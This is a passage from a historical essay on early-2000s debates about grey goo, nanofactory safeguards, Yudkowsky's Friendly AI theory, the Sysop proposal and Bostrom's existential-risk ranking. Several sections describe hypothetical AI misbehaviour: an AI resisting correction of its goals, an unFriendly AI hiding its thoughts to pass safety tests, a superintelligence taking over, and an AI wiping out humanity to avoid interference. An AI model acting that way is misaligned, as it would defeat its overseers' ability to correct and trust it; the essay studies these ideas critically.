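The limit he relied on most was heat. Building a kilogram of machinery would give off about 100 megajoules by Drexler's estimate for ordinary designs, and the Earth can lose heat only by radiating it into space. A warmer planet radiates more, so each temperature allows the swarm a certain rate of work:

shortest time for the last doubling = heat released ÷ (heat the Earth radiates at that temperature − heat it receives from the Sun)

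Without any replicators, the Earth in his model has an average temperature of 8°C. His results, converted from seconds, depend heavily on how efficient the machines are:

| Average temperature of the Earth | Last doubling at 100 megajoules per kilogram | Last doubling at 0.1 megajoules per kilogram |
|---|---|---|
| 12°C | 19 months | 14 hours |
| 27°C | 4 months | 3 hours |
| 47°C | 6 to 7 weeks | 1 hour |
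| 100°C | 12 days | 17 minutes |

Freitas assumed that climatologists would immediately notice warming of about 4°C, and concluded that a swarm that stayed within that limit would need about twenty months to consume the biosphere. A faster swarm would produce more heat and be detected sooner. He therefore recommended continuous infrared surveillance of the Earth's surface by satellite.

The estimate of twenty months looks too long by Freitas's own figures. It assumes that the swarm gives off 5 × 10²³ joules, or 100 megajoules for every kilogram of living matter, but he calculated elsewhere in the paper that burning the entire biosphere would release only about 10²³ joules. At 4°C of warming, the Earth could radiate that much away in about four months. Four months would still give some warning, unless somebody achieved the efficiency in the last column. Drexler thought such efficiency possible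 in theory, but living cells do not come near it, and Freitas knew of no design that did.

### Dust, plankton and deliberate attack

Freitas also considered "grey dust", a swarm of airborne machines that would run on sunlight and copy themselves from gases in the air rather than from plants. He estimated that they could cover the sky in two days. Instruments that measure sunlight would detect them when they blocked about 1 per cent of it, three and a half hours before they blocked it all. More sensitive dust monitors might extend the warning to about fourteen hours.

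As a defence, he proposed that a million sites around the world each launch 88 kilograms of machines that could not copy themselves. These would spread a fine mesh of carbon fibres above the dust and sweep the whole atmosphere in about a day. The sky would go dark well before the sweep finished, but the defenders could still catch up, because the dust needs sunlight and could no longer grow exponentially once it blocked all the light. The defensive machines would have to be built beforehand, since nobody could make 88,000 tonnes of them in a few hours without using replicators.

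He calculated that ordinary instruments could detect "grey plankton", machines that would multiply on the seabed before moving to land, by their warmth once about 20,000 tonnes of them had spread over the ocean floor. This partly answers the scenario Yudkowsky had described in January 1999, in which a speck of dust sinks into the sea and multiplies there. A swarm that has to consume the biosphere would still be at an early stage at 20,000 tonnes, but that is more than enough machinery to build the hidden bombs Yudkowsky feared.

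Freitas thought deliberate attacks were harder to stop than accidents because an attacker could use machines that first multiply in secret, then stop copying and only destroy. While the machines are multiplying, the defender has three advantages: it can prepare large numbers of its own machines in advance, those machines do not have to spend effort copying themselves, and wrecking a complex machine takes less work than building one. Once the attacker's machines switch to destruction, only the first advantage still fully applies.

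He also gave a rule for how many defenders it takes to stop a swarm from growing:

mass of defenders ≥ (time to find and disable one attacker ÷ attacker's copying time) × mass of attackers

If the attackers copy themselves every 100 seconds and a defender needs ten seconds to deal with each one, the defenders need a tenth of the attackers' mass. If finding each attacker takes an hour, they need 36 times the attackers' mass. The defence therefore depends on surveillance. Freitas estimated that about 1,000 cubic metres of microscopic monitors, using ten gigawatts of power, could look inside every non-bacterial cell on Earth about once a year. Monitors inside a human body could detect a milligram of hostile machines, which would take about sixty years to kill the person.

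Freitas and Merkle quote Joy's reply of late 2000, in which he called such a shield "outlandishly dangerous" and could not imagine that anyone would try to use it. Judging by the numbers, a shield against replicators appears physically possible, but that does not settle whether it would be safe. It would put some organization's machines inside every plant and animal, and its safety would depend on the same kinds of control as the safety of the replicators.

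On the Extropians list, Finney (2000), in *Freitas on Gray Goo*, thanked Freitas for "providing hard numbers in a debate which has too often been about generalities", but had several concerns about the numbers. Yudkowsky objected that a battle against grey goo would come late, and that the world would first have to survive the fighter jets and nuclear weapons he expected countries to make. He wrote that even if every detail of the paper was true, this did not mean there was "a safe path to nanotechnology". Yudkowsky was right that the calculation was limited in scope. It was useful in making grey goo look detectable and perhaps stoppable, but it did not address nanowar, on which the case for building AI first had rested.

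### Factories without free-standing replicators

The safety proposals of 2000 assumed that somebody would build replicators and have to control them. In a 2004 paper, "Safe Exponential Manufacturing", the nanotechnology researcher Chris Phoenix and Drexler argued instead that molecular manufacturing does not need machines that can copy themselves on their own, and that using them would be inefficient and needlessly complicated.

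Their alternative is the nanofactory, in which the molecular tools are fixed in place. Merkle had described a layout for one in 1997. Each tool depends on the factory for power, materials and instructions, and if removed would be as inert as "a light bulb pulled from its socket", as the Foresight Institute put it. Growth can still be exponential, because a factory can make the parts for another factory, which can make more. But this doubling, which first made people think of a race, happens only when somebody supplies the factory and tells it what to build.

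Phoenix had also founded a small organization, the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology, with Mike Treder in 2002. According to the Center, a machine could become grey goo only if it could move through the environment, protect itself with a shell, carry a full set of blueprints and a computer to read them, break down random chemicals into usable ones, and build copies of itself from those. The tools in a factory do only the last of these, and only while they are connected. The Center concluded that molecular manufacturing posed "absolutely no risk of creating gray goo by accident at any point".

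This is a good argument about factories of this design, but it does not rule out an accident with another design. The Center agreed that somebody could combine the five abilities on purpose. It saw little military or commercial reason to do so, but it worried about blackmail and about hobbyists like those who release computer viruses written by others. Phoenix and Drexler wanted governments to ban building anything that resembled a dangerous self-replicating machine.

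Freitas had proposed a similar moratorium in 2000, on hardware that could forage and copy itself in the open. Freitas and Merkle admitted that some people could break such a ban, like any other. They rejected Joy's ban but accepted this one because it takes nothing useful away from people who obey it. Responsible companies could still build factories, and responsible governments could still work on defences, so cheaters would not get a lead in the technology as a whole.

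The Foresight Institute adopted the new approach in version 4 of its guidelines, also in 2004. It turned the rules into scorecards on which researchers, companies and governments could score themselves from 0 to 5 on each rule. Researchers could earn points for using no self-replicating machines at all. Jacobstein (2006), in *Foresight Guidelines for Responsible Nanotechnology Development*, still thought that a defence might need some kind of controlled replicators to respond quickly enough to an attack. He conceded that a sophisticated enemy could reprogram such a defence to attack itself, and expected attackers and defenders to keep adapting to each other like predators and prey.

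Once grey goo seemed mostly avoidable, weapons became the main remaining danger. Phoenix and Drexler thought that weapons would be easier to build than replicators and would attract more investment, so the risks should be considered "in the context of military competition and arms control". Jacobstein thought the main risk was what the factories would make, including large quantities of cheap and very strong conventional arms. Gubrud and Yudkowsky had said much the same in the 1990s. But Gubrud had also proposed limits on the quantity of arms, enforced by inspections, whereas the guidelines still supported no particular treaty. The Institute had found that existing arms-control agreements probably did not cover such weapons, and it opposed listing molecular manufacturing itself because, like chemistry, it was a way of producing things. The proposals were now quite detailed about preventing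 grey goo, which their proponents considered avoidable, but offered much less on controlling weapons.

### Hurrying because it is dangerous

The Center for Responsible Nanotechnology also tried to deal with weapons. It argued that molecular manufacturing should be developed soon because it was dangerous. Chemistry, microscopes and design software were improving every year, so a first nanofactory would get easier and cheaper to build even if nobody was trying to build one. While it was still hard, perhaps only one large programme could succeed, and governments could supervise it. If they waited, several countries and companies might be able to build one at about the same time, and nobody would be able to control them all.

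The Center therefore wanted a single international programme to develop the technology quickly and then give people around the world sealed nanofactories that built only permitted products. An international administration would decide what to permit, and the machines would be designed to resist tampering. Users could design freely within the limits, for instance by combining approved building blocks. If nearly everyone could get cheap goods from a restricted factory, few would have reason to pay for an unrestricted one.

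This improves on the guidelines in one respect, because it reduces the motive to cheat as well as forbidding cheating. It works best on companies and ordinary users. A government that wants weapons would still want its own factory, and the Center's reasoning implies that building one would keep getting easier after the international programme finished. The administration would then need to stop that government, either with inspectors or with the superior force that a lead in molecular manufacturing gives. The leading force that Drexler proposed in 1986 faced the same problem, but it was an alliance of democracies, while the Center's administration would have to include countries that distrusted one another from the start.

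By then Joy had moved some way towards this position. In late 2003 he said that people had to help "the good guys" get a head start, because the technologies would not stop on their own. Freitas and Merkle presented this as an admission. It is hard to reconcile with refusing to develop the technology, since getting a head start requires developing it.

The urgency of these proposals depended on when molecular manufacturing would arrive, and supporters disagreed about that. When the Foresight Institute announced its guidelines in 2000, it described full nanotechnology as "still decades away", which would leave plenty of time to discuss rules. In April 2005 the Center thought general-purpose molecular manufacturing was likely within ten years. A year later, Jacobstein wrote that it might take more than a decade to develop and mature. If the Institute's first estimate was right, the Center's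 hurry would have given up time that governments might have used to agree on an administration.

### Protection from AI

The Center gave its ten-year forecast in a comment on artificial general intelligence, or AGI, meaning a machine with abilities as broad as a person's. Lenat, the author of Eurisko, had told *New Scientist* that he expected a singularity in less than ten years. He based this on Cyc, a program to which his company had given some three million statements of common-sense knowledge. In its reply, which appears on the site of the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET), the Center said it had no expertise in AGI and could not judge Lenat's forecast. It wrote that "only time will tell" whether molecular manufacturing would come first or AGI would precede it and trigger a singularity.

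The Center thought planning for molecular manufacturing had to begin at once, whether or not superhuman AI was also close, because the technology could lead to "nano-anarchy" or "nano-tyranny" if it arrived before the world was ready. The comment treats the two technologies as separate dangers with separate arrival dates, and does not propose developing nanotechnology as protection against AI.

The other proposals of these years do not deal with AI either. Freitas mentioned it only as one of the dangers that people had recently discussed. The Foresight guidelines of 2000 and 2004 do not discuss it, and one of their rules could make a careless AI more likely. The rule restricts access to the tools of molecular manufacturing but not to its products, unless those products threaten global security. A nanocomputer is a product, so anyone could buy one and try to run a brute-force AI on it, unless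 regulators had already recognised that danger. A restricted nanofactory might keep a hostile AI from making weapons, but only if the AI could not get around the locks, and nobody examined whether it could.

There is therefore very little evidence that anyone in this camp saw safe nanotechnology as a defence against hostile AI. Den Otter had come closest to this view in 1999, but he wanted nanotechnology mainly for uploading, so that he could face a superintelligence as an equal. The nanotechnologists argued that their technology would come soon and needed safeguards of its own.

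A few years later, the Foresight Institute's *Nanotech and AI* (about 2009) made the opposite argument. It predicted that real AI was about a decade off and real nanotechnology a decade after that. It said that which would come first was a perennial question at the Institute's meetings, and warned that people could easily end up with "nano-weapons but no nanofactories". Opponents of technology liked to say that giving humanity such power was like giving loaded guns to children. The post replied that AI, if people built it right, offered a way to give the children "an adult", which no earlier technology had done.

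## 2001: Friendly AI and the race against unFriendly AI

About eight years before that post, Yudkowsky had tried to work out how to build an AI that people could trust with such a role. In September 2000 he began what he expected to be a short companion to *Coding a Transhuman AI*. He released a draft the following April and announced it to the Extropians in *"Friendly AI" appears at last!* (Yudkowsky, 2001). On 15 June the Singularity Institute published the finished version, *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001).

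*The Plan to Singularity* had said little about the goals Yudkowsky's AI would have, and the new document is almost entirely about them. In March 1999 he had refused to be picky about the kind of Singularity he would accept. Now he listed unFriendly AI among the things that could destroy the planet, along with military nanotechnology and biological warfare. He used Bostrom's term for such dangers, existential risks, and noted that a badly programmed superintelligence was fourth on Bostrom's list of eleven ways intelligent life might suddenly end.

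The first AI therefore had to be Friendly, as well as built before a nanowar. Its builders now also had to finish before anyone who had not tried to make their AI Friendly.

### Goals that an AI can correct

Yudkowsky distinguished an AI's final goals, or supergoals, from the steps that serve them. Suppose programmers write a supergoal that the AI treats as correct by definition, then find a mistake in it. Correcting the mistake would give the AI a different goal, and it would then do less to achieve the original one. An AI clever enough to see this may resist the correction.

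His remedy was for the AI to treat its supergoals as hypotheses about what Friendliness really is, something outside the AI itself. Whatever the programmers tell it then counts as evidence. If a programmer types "You have been Fierndly" and corrects the spelling, the AI can learn that her keystrokes are only evidence of what she meant. Later it can learn that she may have her facts wrong or reason badly, and eventually that the design of its own goal system may contain a mistake.

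This would make Friendliness easier to achieve, because the programmers would not have to settle every moral question before they started. But they would have to get the self-correction mechanism right. Yudkowsky assumed that the AI might become superintelligent in weeks or hours and acquire its own nanotechnology, in which case nobody could switch it off and try again.

Nobody had built such a system, and Ben Goertzel, an AI developer who admired the work, doubted that anyone could be sure how one would behave. In a May 2002 message that Yudkowsky quoted in his reply, Goertzel wrote that people are bad at predicting the stability of complex systems from first principles. He compared the arguments of everyone in the discussion to the rough arguments people made about the weather before they knew about chaos.

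Yudkowsky also argued that the programmers should stop improving the AI and launch it once the risk that further work would remove was small compared with the risk that something else would destroy the world in the meantime. Suppose, for illustration, that the world has a 2 per cent chance of destruction each year. The programmers should wait if another year's work would cut the chance of an unFriendly outcome from 20 to 15 per cent, but launch if it would cut it only to 19.5 per cent. This rule corrects the argument for haste that he had given den Otter in January 2000, in which the chance of a benevolent AI was the same however long its makers took.

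### The Sysop

Yudkowsky expected a successful Friendly AI to acquire nanotechnology by the fastest available route. He thought a mind able to work out how proteins fold could develop nanotechnology in the time commercial laboratories took to make DNA to order and turn it into protein. The AI would then probably build a Sysop, the guardian he had described to den Otter the year before, or become one.

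A Sysop would run all the matter in the solar system. An operating system stops one program from writing to another's memory, and a Sysop would likewise stop anyone from killing, injuring or altering another person without permission. Each of the six billion people then alive could take an equal share of the solar system and do almost anything with it.

He wanted a single system because he thought a world of many independent superintelligences could not last. If people kept creating new ones, somebody would eventually create an aggressor, which would consume everyone not already behind another superintelligence's defences. If those defences were perfect, a sadist could create and torture people behind them, and nobody could get in to help. A Sysop would prevent both. It would also stop a molecular weapon or a hostile AI no matter who had built it, whereas Drexler's active shield was meant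 to stop only molecular machines.

Other Extropians disliked the idea. Yudkowsky challenged them to name one concrete thing they should be able to do that a Sysop would forbid. Jim Fehlinger replied in March 2001 that he could at least think of a reason to be nervous, which was that a Sysop would have to be able to outthink any group of its clients to make sure they could not conspire against it.

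That August Brian Atkins, a co-founder of the Singularity Institute, asked what stable outcome was possible other than a Sysop or total death. Sandberg answered that a Sysop was an enlightened despot in a new science-fiction setting. He argued that to rule well, it would have to process about as much information as the society it ruled, and grow whenever that society did. The society would then have to stop growing or end up spending most of its resources on watching itself. He also thought no finite computation could identify every threat, so a Sysop could guarantee safety only by confining people to a small range of technologies. He preferred a society that suffers disasters and keeps developing countermeasures, though he admitted this was messy and hard to analyse.

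Sandberg's alternative works only if each disaster leaves enough people to develop the countermeasures, which Yudkowsky doubted. But Sandberg was right that the question assumes some technologies are instantly devastating and that the only safe course is to keep them in as few hands as possible. Neither assumption was settled.

On 6 December 2001 Yudkowsky gave up trying to persuade people of the Sysop Scenario, though he had found no fault in it. "Consider the Sysop Scenario junked," he wrote. He blamed an instinct that makes people see any powerful mind as a tribal chief, and insisted that the scenario had nothing to do with Friendly AI. In a message he forwarded the same morning, he called the Sysop a prediction rather than a decision, because the first Friendly superintelligence would decide whether the world needed one.

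### Why AI should come before nanotechnology

The last main chapter of *Creating Friendly AI* is about policy. Yudkowsky still believed that AI was inherently safer than nanotechnology, but he now called this "logically beside the point". He instead compared how far success with each technology would reduce the danger from the other. Friendly AI could help people deal with nanotechnology, but people who had made nanotechnology safe would still face most of the danger from AI. He concluded that it was best to confront Friendly AI first.

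This argument is better than the ones he had used against den Otter, because it could hold even if AI were more dangerous than nanotechnology. But it is incomplete, because a full comparison of the two orders must also include the chance of success in each and whether waiting would improve that chance.

It also depends heavily on the Sysop, which would remove the danger of nanotechnology entirely. Without a Sysop, the benefits Yudkowsky listed are modest. Friendly AIs of roughly human ability would work on defences, refuse to design weapons and give unbiased advice in politics. In a footnote he imagined one telling an employer with bad intentions to buy a "tool-level AI" instead, which a government that wanted molecular weapons could do.

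Yudkowsky gave less attention to how nanotechnology might reduce the danger of AI. Den Otter's answer had been uploading, which would let human beings become the first superintelligences. Yudkowsky replied that people should prefer a Friendly AI even if they had a working uploading device, because they could test the AI more severely. They could shut down half its mind, feed it false information, remove its safeguards, and see whether it still made the right moral decisions. But he had also advised designers to assume that an unFriendly AI could probably hide its thoughts if it tried. On that assumption, an unFriendly AI could pass the test.

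### More hardware, less skill

Yudkowsky next argued that the skill required to build an AI keeps falling, because programmers with more computing power need less insight. In March 2001 a chip could perform about a billion operations a second, and the figure was doubling every couple of years. The power of the largest supercomputers was growing faster, and the combined power of all the machines on the Internet was growing faster still. Yudkowsky pictured the required skill as a line that starts far above human ability and slowly sinks towards a row of peaks, which stand for the best AI projects. AI arrives when the line touches the highest peak.

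He argued that faster computers make AI easier to build but don't make Friendliness easier, because Friendliness takes understanding. When AI first becomes possible, only brilliant people will be able to build it, and he hoped that anyone so brilliant could also make it Friendly. As AI gets easier to build, people will be able to build one without being able to make it Friendly. Eventually any good hacker could build an AI. With a single computer a thousand times as powerful as a brain, or a network a million times as powerful, someone might even create one by accident. The best time to build a Friendly AI is therefore soon after anybody can build an AI at all, because delay makes it easier for careless people to build one.

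Figures from the time give a rough date for this danger. IBM planned a machine that would perform 10¹⁵ operations a second in 2005, and estimates of the brain's speed ranged from 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁷. If the speed of the fastest supercomputer doubled every year after 2005, it would be a thousand times as powerful as a brain by about 2012 on the low estimate and 2022 on the high one.

The claim that computing power can replace insight had some support, since Deep Blue had beaten Kasparov in much this way. Yudkowsky had less support for the claim that computing power does not make Friendliness easier. He first wrote "Not obviously so" when he asked whether faster computers would help, but two paragraphs later he listed the difficulty as constant. Faster computers might well help, for instance by letting researchers build many weak AIs and study how their goals go wrong.

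Yudkowsky also failed to distinguish between delaying research on Friendliness and delaying AI itself. He was right that putting off the research does not make the problem easier, but if other people slowed their work on AI while it continued, the researchers would have more time. Whether such a slowdown would be worthwhile depends on how fast the theory improves compared with the hardware. In 2001 he thought he had a workable theory that he would go on improving. Two years later he called it "confessedly incomplete" and agreed that it was alarming not to have the whole specification, so more time would have been quite valuable then.

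On its own, the argument favors slowing the growth of computing power. Yudkowsky opposed that too, because slower computers would hold back AI and let nanotechnology get ahead of it. The races against careless programmers and against nanotechnological weapons required opposite policies on hardware, and he gave priority to the danger of nanotechnology.

### Ten rivals or a hundred

If careful programmers have to finish before careless ones, it matters how much extra work the care takes. Yudkowsky predicted that even a project in a great hurry would spend at most a tenth as many programmer-hours on Friendliness as on the rest of the AI. At that ratio, a careful team that needed eleven years could have finished in ten by leaving Friendliness out. He thought differences in money and talent between projects would matter much more.

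Yudkowsky presented the figure as a prediction of his own theory, and nobody had yet written either part of the program. His experience as an author was less encouraging. He told the Extropians that the companion paper, which was meant to be short, had taken him eight months and come out at 740 kilobytes, compared with 360 for the rest of the AI design. A paper's length doesn't measure programming time, but his estimate covers only the programming, and the research that has to come first might take longer.

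A careful team might also want to slow its AI down at the critical moment. Under a safeguard called "controlled ascent", the AI would count the improvements it had made to itself. After 50,000 that no programmer had checked, it would stop trying to grow and call for help, and at 51,000 it would halt until someone came. Because rivals can catch up during such a pause, Yudkowsky wanted it to be short compared with the differences in speed between projects. A team could pause for a month and stay ahead if its nearest rival were a year behind, but not if the rival were a week behind.

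In May 2001, replying to a subscriber named Samantha Atkins, Yudkowsky gave further reasons against a long slowdown. He argued that an AI that had already become unFriendly would refuse to slow down. If all the Friendly AIs agreed to wait, somebody would eventually build an unFriendly one that would not, and a smart Friendly AI might refuse to wait for that reason. He also expected politicians to procrastinate forever rather than use the time.

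These are real difficulties, but under his solution the time available for the safety check depends on how close the nearest rival is. A team with a new and doubtful design might need a longer pause than its lead allows. The leading projects could solve this by agreeing to pause together, but Yudkowsky was relying on persuasion and had no way to enforce an agreement.

All of this applies while AI takes skill to build. With abundant computing power, programmers could breed AIs by directed evolution, generating huge numbers of variants and keeping the best. Teaching the AI to be Friendly would then be most of the remaining work, so a project that skipped it would win. Yudkowsky thought that humanity might survive this with ten leading projects, but not with a hundred.

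He did not calculate this, but a simple example shows the effect. Suppose that each project independently has a 95 per cent chance of taking Friendliness seriously. The chance that all of them do so is 60 per cent with ten projects and 0.6 per cent with a hundred. If each project's chance is 99 per cent, the results are 90 and 37 per cent. Real projects influence one another, and the numbers ten and a hundred were Yudkowsky's guesses. Still, the example suggests a drawback to public approval of AI, which he welcomed because it would speed AI up relative to nanotechnology. Approval would probably also attract more projects.

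### A small chance of avoiding all risk

Yudkowsky believed that people who are not used to thinking about existential risks find them all equally unacceptable, and so choose badly between them. In his example, one policy has a 5 per cent chance of avoiding all risk but otherwise leads to a 90 per cent risk of catastrophe, while another always carries a 20 per cent risk. Someone who cannot accept any risk may prefer the first policy, although its total risk is 0.95 × 0.90, or 85.5 per cent. The first policy would be better only if its chance of avoiding all risk were more than about 78 per cent.

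The arithmetic is correct, but the result depends on the 90 per cent figure. If people who tried to avoid the danger and failed faced the same 20 per cent risk as everyone else, the attempt would lower the total risk to 19 per cent. Yudkowsky therefore needed to show that a failed attempt to stop AI would make it much more dangerous.

Yudkowsky tried to show this in his reply to Joy, who had proposed relinquishing the most dangerous technologies. In February 2001 he had told the Extropians that all the threats Joy described were "more or less real" and that only the remedies were unworkable. In *Creating Friendly AI* he objected to Joy's repeated use of the word "we". If "we" were united enough to give up AI, he wrote, "we" could more easily end world hunger. At most, he argued, the United States and many other countries might ban AI. Computers would keep improving until a country that ignored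 the ban could build it, then a faction, and then a lone hacker. He would not believe that anyone could stop the computer industry until they had rid the world of nuclear weapons, which have few civilian uses.

He thought a failed ban would be worse than no ban, because it would drive AI projects out of public view, keep the theory of Friendliness from spreading through universities, and give the lead to people who cared less about Friendliness.

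The Foresight Institute had made a similar case against an incomplete ban on nanotechnology, but the few who broke the ban might be too few to make progress. Yudkowsky's argument about computing power largely removes this weakness, because improving hardware would eventually make up for their small numbers and lack of skill. But the argument holds only if hardware keeps improving and they can get it. Computer chips come from large factories, which are much easier to find than a programmer. Yudkowsky considered only a worldwide retreat from computing, not narrower limits on who could own the most powerful machines.

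### Regulation and the brightest researchers

Yudkowsky also rejected regulation. An inspector could check whether a replicator encrypted its blueprint, as the Foresight Guidelines required, but not whether an AI and its programmers shared the same aims, or whether the programmers had been honest with themselves about their reasons. He compared such regulation to a law requiring programmers to write code in well-separated modules. People who did not understand the idea would write code that only looked right.

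He also expected politicians to choose the wrong rules. Almost everyone who had proposed a rule to him wanted something unbreakable, like Asimov's Laws. He feared that a committee would see an AI's ability to correct its own goals as a loophole and have the programmers close it, even though his whole design depended on that ability.

He argued that "the most advanced projects will have the brightest AI researchers", who would be the most likely to solve the problem of Friendliness. This is hard to reconcile with his claim that talent matters less as computers improve. He conceded that a review board could do some good if there were so many leading projects that at least one was less competent than the board. By his own reasoning, cheaper computing would make this more likely, so the case for a board should become stronger as the danger grows.

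In *Critique of the SIAI Guidelines on Friendly AI*, the computer scientist Bill Hibbard (2003) criticized the same point for a different reason. He expected the most dangerous AIs to run on five-billion-dollar computers owned by companies and governments, not on researchers' desktops. He thought these owners would choose profit or political and military power as the AIs' values. He argued that only a strong public movement could get governments to make the owners protect everyone's interests.

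The next day Yudkowsky replied that the danger was accident, not selfishness. He argued that anyone who knew how to give an AI chosen values could give it fair ones, and that anyone who did not would destroy the world whatever their intentions. He found it hard to believe that someone with such deep understanding would use it for something "so small and mean". He was right that a selfish goal is no easier to install correctly than a generous one. But the rest of his reply assumes that understanding and good character are linked. He had no evidence for this, and the owners Hibbard described could hire people who had that understanding.

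He later told Hibbard that no guidelines he could write would make a project safe unless its researchers understood the subject well enough to have written them themselves. This is a stronger objection to regulation than any in *Creating Friendly AI* (2001), but it also counts against the alternative he had proposed.

### Selective support

Yudkowsky called his own policy "selective support", which meant choosing the technology that should arrive first and helping to develop it. A ban does no good until its advocates have enough political power to pass and enforce it. A project's supporter can help a little immediately, and each additional supporter adds to the effect.

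The Singularity Institute planned to run its own Friendly AI project, spread the theory, and persuade other projects to adopt it. It hoped to employ a "Friendship Evangelist", who would not work on its own programming and so could sign other companies' secrecy agreements. It asked those companies only to build each structural feature one step before they needed it, and to supply the tenth of the moral content that would provide nine-tenths of the benefit. These modest requirements suited a race, since a company that found Friendliness too demanding would probably leave it out. But an evangelist with a short list of requirements would not achieve much if only people who could have written the guidelines could use them safely.

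The policy also suited Yudkowsky. He concluded that a nonprofit had more freedom to take precautions than a company, that governments should stay out, and that supporting the Singularity Institute was one of the most effective things an outsider could do. The Institute had just obtained charitable status and was accepting donations, according to the Foresight Institute's *"Friendly AI" now open for commentary* (2001). Yudkowsky had wanted to put AI first since 1998, before the Singularity Institute existed, so he had not invented the argument to raise money. But he was again finding new reasons for a course he had already chosen. The claims that helped his project most, that Friendliness takes little extra effort and that the best researchers will be in front, were among those with the least evidence.

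### The reception

Yudkowsky presented the theory of Friendly AI at a Foresight Institute gathering in the autumn of 2000, before it was published. Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, was in the audience. According to Yudkowsky, Minsky worried that an AI asked to solve the Goldbach conjecture, a famous problem about prime numbers, might wipe out humanity to stop people from interfering. Yudkowsky thought this was an elementary confusion, in which a step towards a goal defeats the goal itself, and he dismissed Minsky.

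In *Creating Friendly AI* he answered a similar example by pointing out that everyone can see such an AI is behaving badly. An AI with the same understanding, and with Friendliness as its highest goal, would see it too. But in Minsky's example the makers gave the AI nothing except a problem to solve, as a careless project might.

The Foresight Institute's website announced the draft in April 2001, using text that Yudkowsky had submitted, and he hoped to discuss it at the gathering that weekend. Drexler praised the finished version in one sentence, crediting the Singularity Institute with beginning to fill one of the greatest "blank spots" in the picture of the future, but he did not say there that AI should come before nanotechnology. He had taken an interest in the subject before. The Foresight Institute's *"Ethics for Machines" paper* (2000) records that he strongly recommended Josh Hall's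 work on machine ethics.

The theory also reached readers of Ray Kurzweil's website, KurzweilAI.net, which published *What is Friendly AI?* on 3 May 2001. This short introduction contrasted Friendly AI with the hostile machines of *The Matrix* and *Terminator*. In *Robot Ethics*, the academic philosophers Blake, Stahl and Fairweather judged the Singularity Institute's analysis insufficient and proposed another approach.

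Goertzel was the Institute's best evidence that persuasion could work. He called *Creating Friendly AI* the most intelligent writing about AI he had read in many years. *Novamente goal system* (Goertzel 2002), a draft description of his own AI project, included a goal named MaximizeFriendliness, which he called very close to Yudkowsky's concept. But a developer could adopt this goal without accepting the hard takeoff that Yudkowsky had designed it to survive. In 2000, Goertzel had seemed to expect a Friendly AI to grow slowly within the human economy, and Yudkowsky had hoped to change his mind or at least get him to design for something faster.

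Samantha Atkins had objected to the strategy itself. In September 2000, after the Singularity Institute gave up its open-source plan, Atkins asked how a small, closed group differed from "my nerds are smarter than your nerds". She also asked what right it had to withhold technology that might make the transition easier for everyone, and why it thought it didn't need outsiders to spot its mistakes. She preferred to try several approaches, including networks that would help people think and make decisions together. Yudkowsky thought such schemes too complicated, because "we have to win as fast as possible". In May 2001, with the draft in circulation, Atkins still thought the fast path relied on "friggin magic", since it assumed that people could build a superintelligence and also make it wise. Yudkowsky had at least let outsiders look for mistakes in the theory by publishing it, but the Institute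 still intended to write the AI in private.

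## 2002 to 2006: The argument about which technology should arrive first

At the Foresight Institute gathering of April 2001, where Yudkowsky hoped to discuss his draft on Friendly AI, Bostrom gave a talk on how humanity might end. The Future of Humanity Institute's *Bangs, Whimpers, Shrieks, and Crunches* (2015) gives the talk's subtitle as "How Things Could Go Horribly Wrong". Three weeks after the talk, Bostrom told the Extropians list in a message titled *Existential Risks* (2001) that he had a presentable written version. The *Journal of Evolution and Technology* published the paper in 2002, bringing the mailing lists' argument about AI and nanotechnology into academic writing.

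Bostrom, then a philosopher at Yale, drew heavily on the same circle. He thanked Gubrud, Freitas, Hanson, Treder and Brian Atkins for comments and Joy for discussions. It is hard to tell who first compared the two orders of arrival. Before the paper was published, Yudkowsky asked on the list whether it was out yet, and said in the same message that it was better to develop Friendly AI before nanotechnology than after. Bostrom cited a draft of Yudkowsky's work for its analysis of badly chosen goals, not for the order of arrival.

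### Ranking the ways to go extinct

In *Existential Risks*, Bostrom (2002) sorted dangers by how many people they affect and how badly. An existential risk affects everyone, and either ends intelligent life that originated on Earth or permanently and drastically reduces what it can become. He argued that people cannot manage such risks by trial and error, because they would have no chance to try again after a failure.

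He divided existential disasters into four kinds. In a "bang", intelligent life dies out suddenly. In a "crunch", people survive but never develop much further. In a "shriek", they or their machines develop further, but achieve only a small part of what would have been desirable. In a "whimper", an advanced civilisation slowly loses the things people value.

Bostrom listed the bangs in rough order of probability. He put the deliberate misuse of nanotechnology first and nuclear war second. The third was that the world is a computer simulation and somebody turns it off. A badly programmed superintelligence came fourth, an engineered disease fifth, and grey goo sixth. He offered the order mainly as a basis for discussion and gave no probabilities for individual items. However, he thought it would be misguided to put the total risk of existential disaster below 25 per cent.

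Ranking AI fourth may understate his concern about it, because the list covers only extinction. His shrieks category included a superintelligence that takes over and pursues faulty goals, and a small group that uses the first superintelligence to rule. It also included an uploaded person who enhances himself and then stops anyone else from uploading, the outcome Yudkowsky had predicted for den Otter's plan.

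Bostrom put nanotechnology first because he thought a destructive replicator would be considerably easier to build than an active shield, so he expected a period in which the weapon existed without a defence. He also repeated Gubrud's argument that molecular manufacturing would make both arms races and crises unstable. But the first enemy he described was one malicious person with self-copying machines, whereas Gubrud and Yudkowsky had worried mostly about states. A person who wants everyone to die has no reason to fear the retaliation that may deter a state.

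If nanotechnology did come first, Bostrom thought governments might have to use force to get through this period. He imagined that one laboratory had just built an assembler, others were close behind, and designs for dangerous replicators were already on the Internet. A coalition of states would then have to limit what anyone could do with assemblers until defences were ready. If a country refused to join and persuasion failed, Bostrom thought the coalition should attack it, even if it had not started any violence. He wanted the coalition to use no more force than necessary and suggested compensating the people of the country it attacked. His proposal resembles Drexler's leading force, but Bostrom was willing to accept a war, which Drexler had hoped to avoid.

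### Changing the order of arrival

Bostrom doubted, for much the same reasons as Drexler, that anyone could make a ban that nobody would violate. A ban on ozone-destroying chemicals may work well enough despite some violations, but a single violation of a ban on replicators that survive outdoors could end humanity.

Nick Bostrom thought people had more influence over how fast each technology develops, and perhaps over which comes first, than over whether it is developed at all. He proposed a policy of differential technological development, which means slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that reduce the dangers of others. In biology, for example, governments would promote vaccines, antiviral drugs and sensors, and delay biological weapons for as long as possible. In nanotechnology, he wanted defences to be in place before many independent powers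 could attack. He wrote that work that helps attack and defence equally makes no difference to security unless a responsible country does it and so increases its lead.

Drexler had wanted shields developed before weapons since 1986, and Yudkowsky had been choosing between technologies by their arrival dates since 1999. Bostrom turned their reasoning into a rule that others could apply to any technology. The rule is easy to apply to a vaccine but not to superintelligence, which Bostrom considered both one of the gravest dangers and one of the technologies most worth promoting.

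He gave three reasons for wanting it early:

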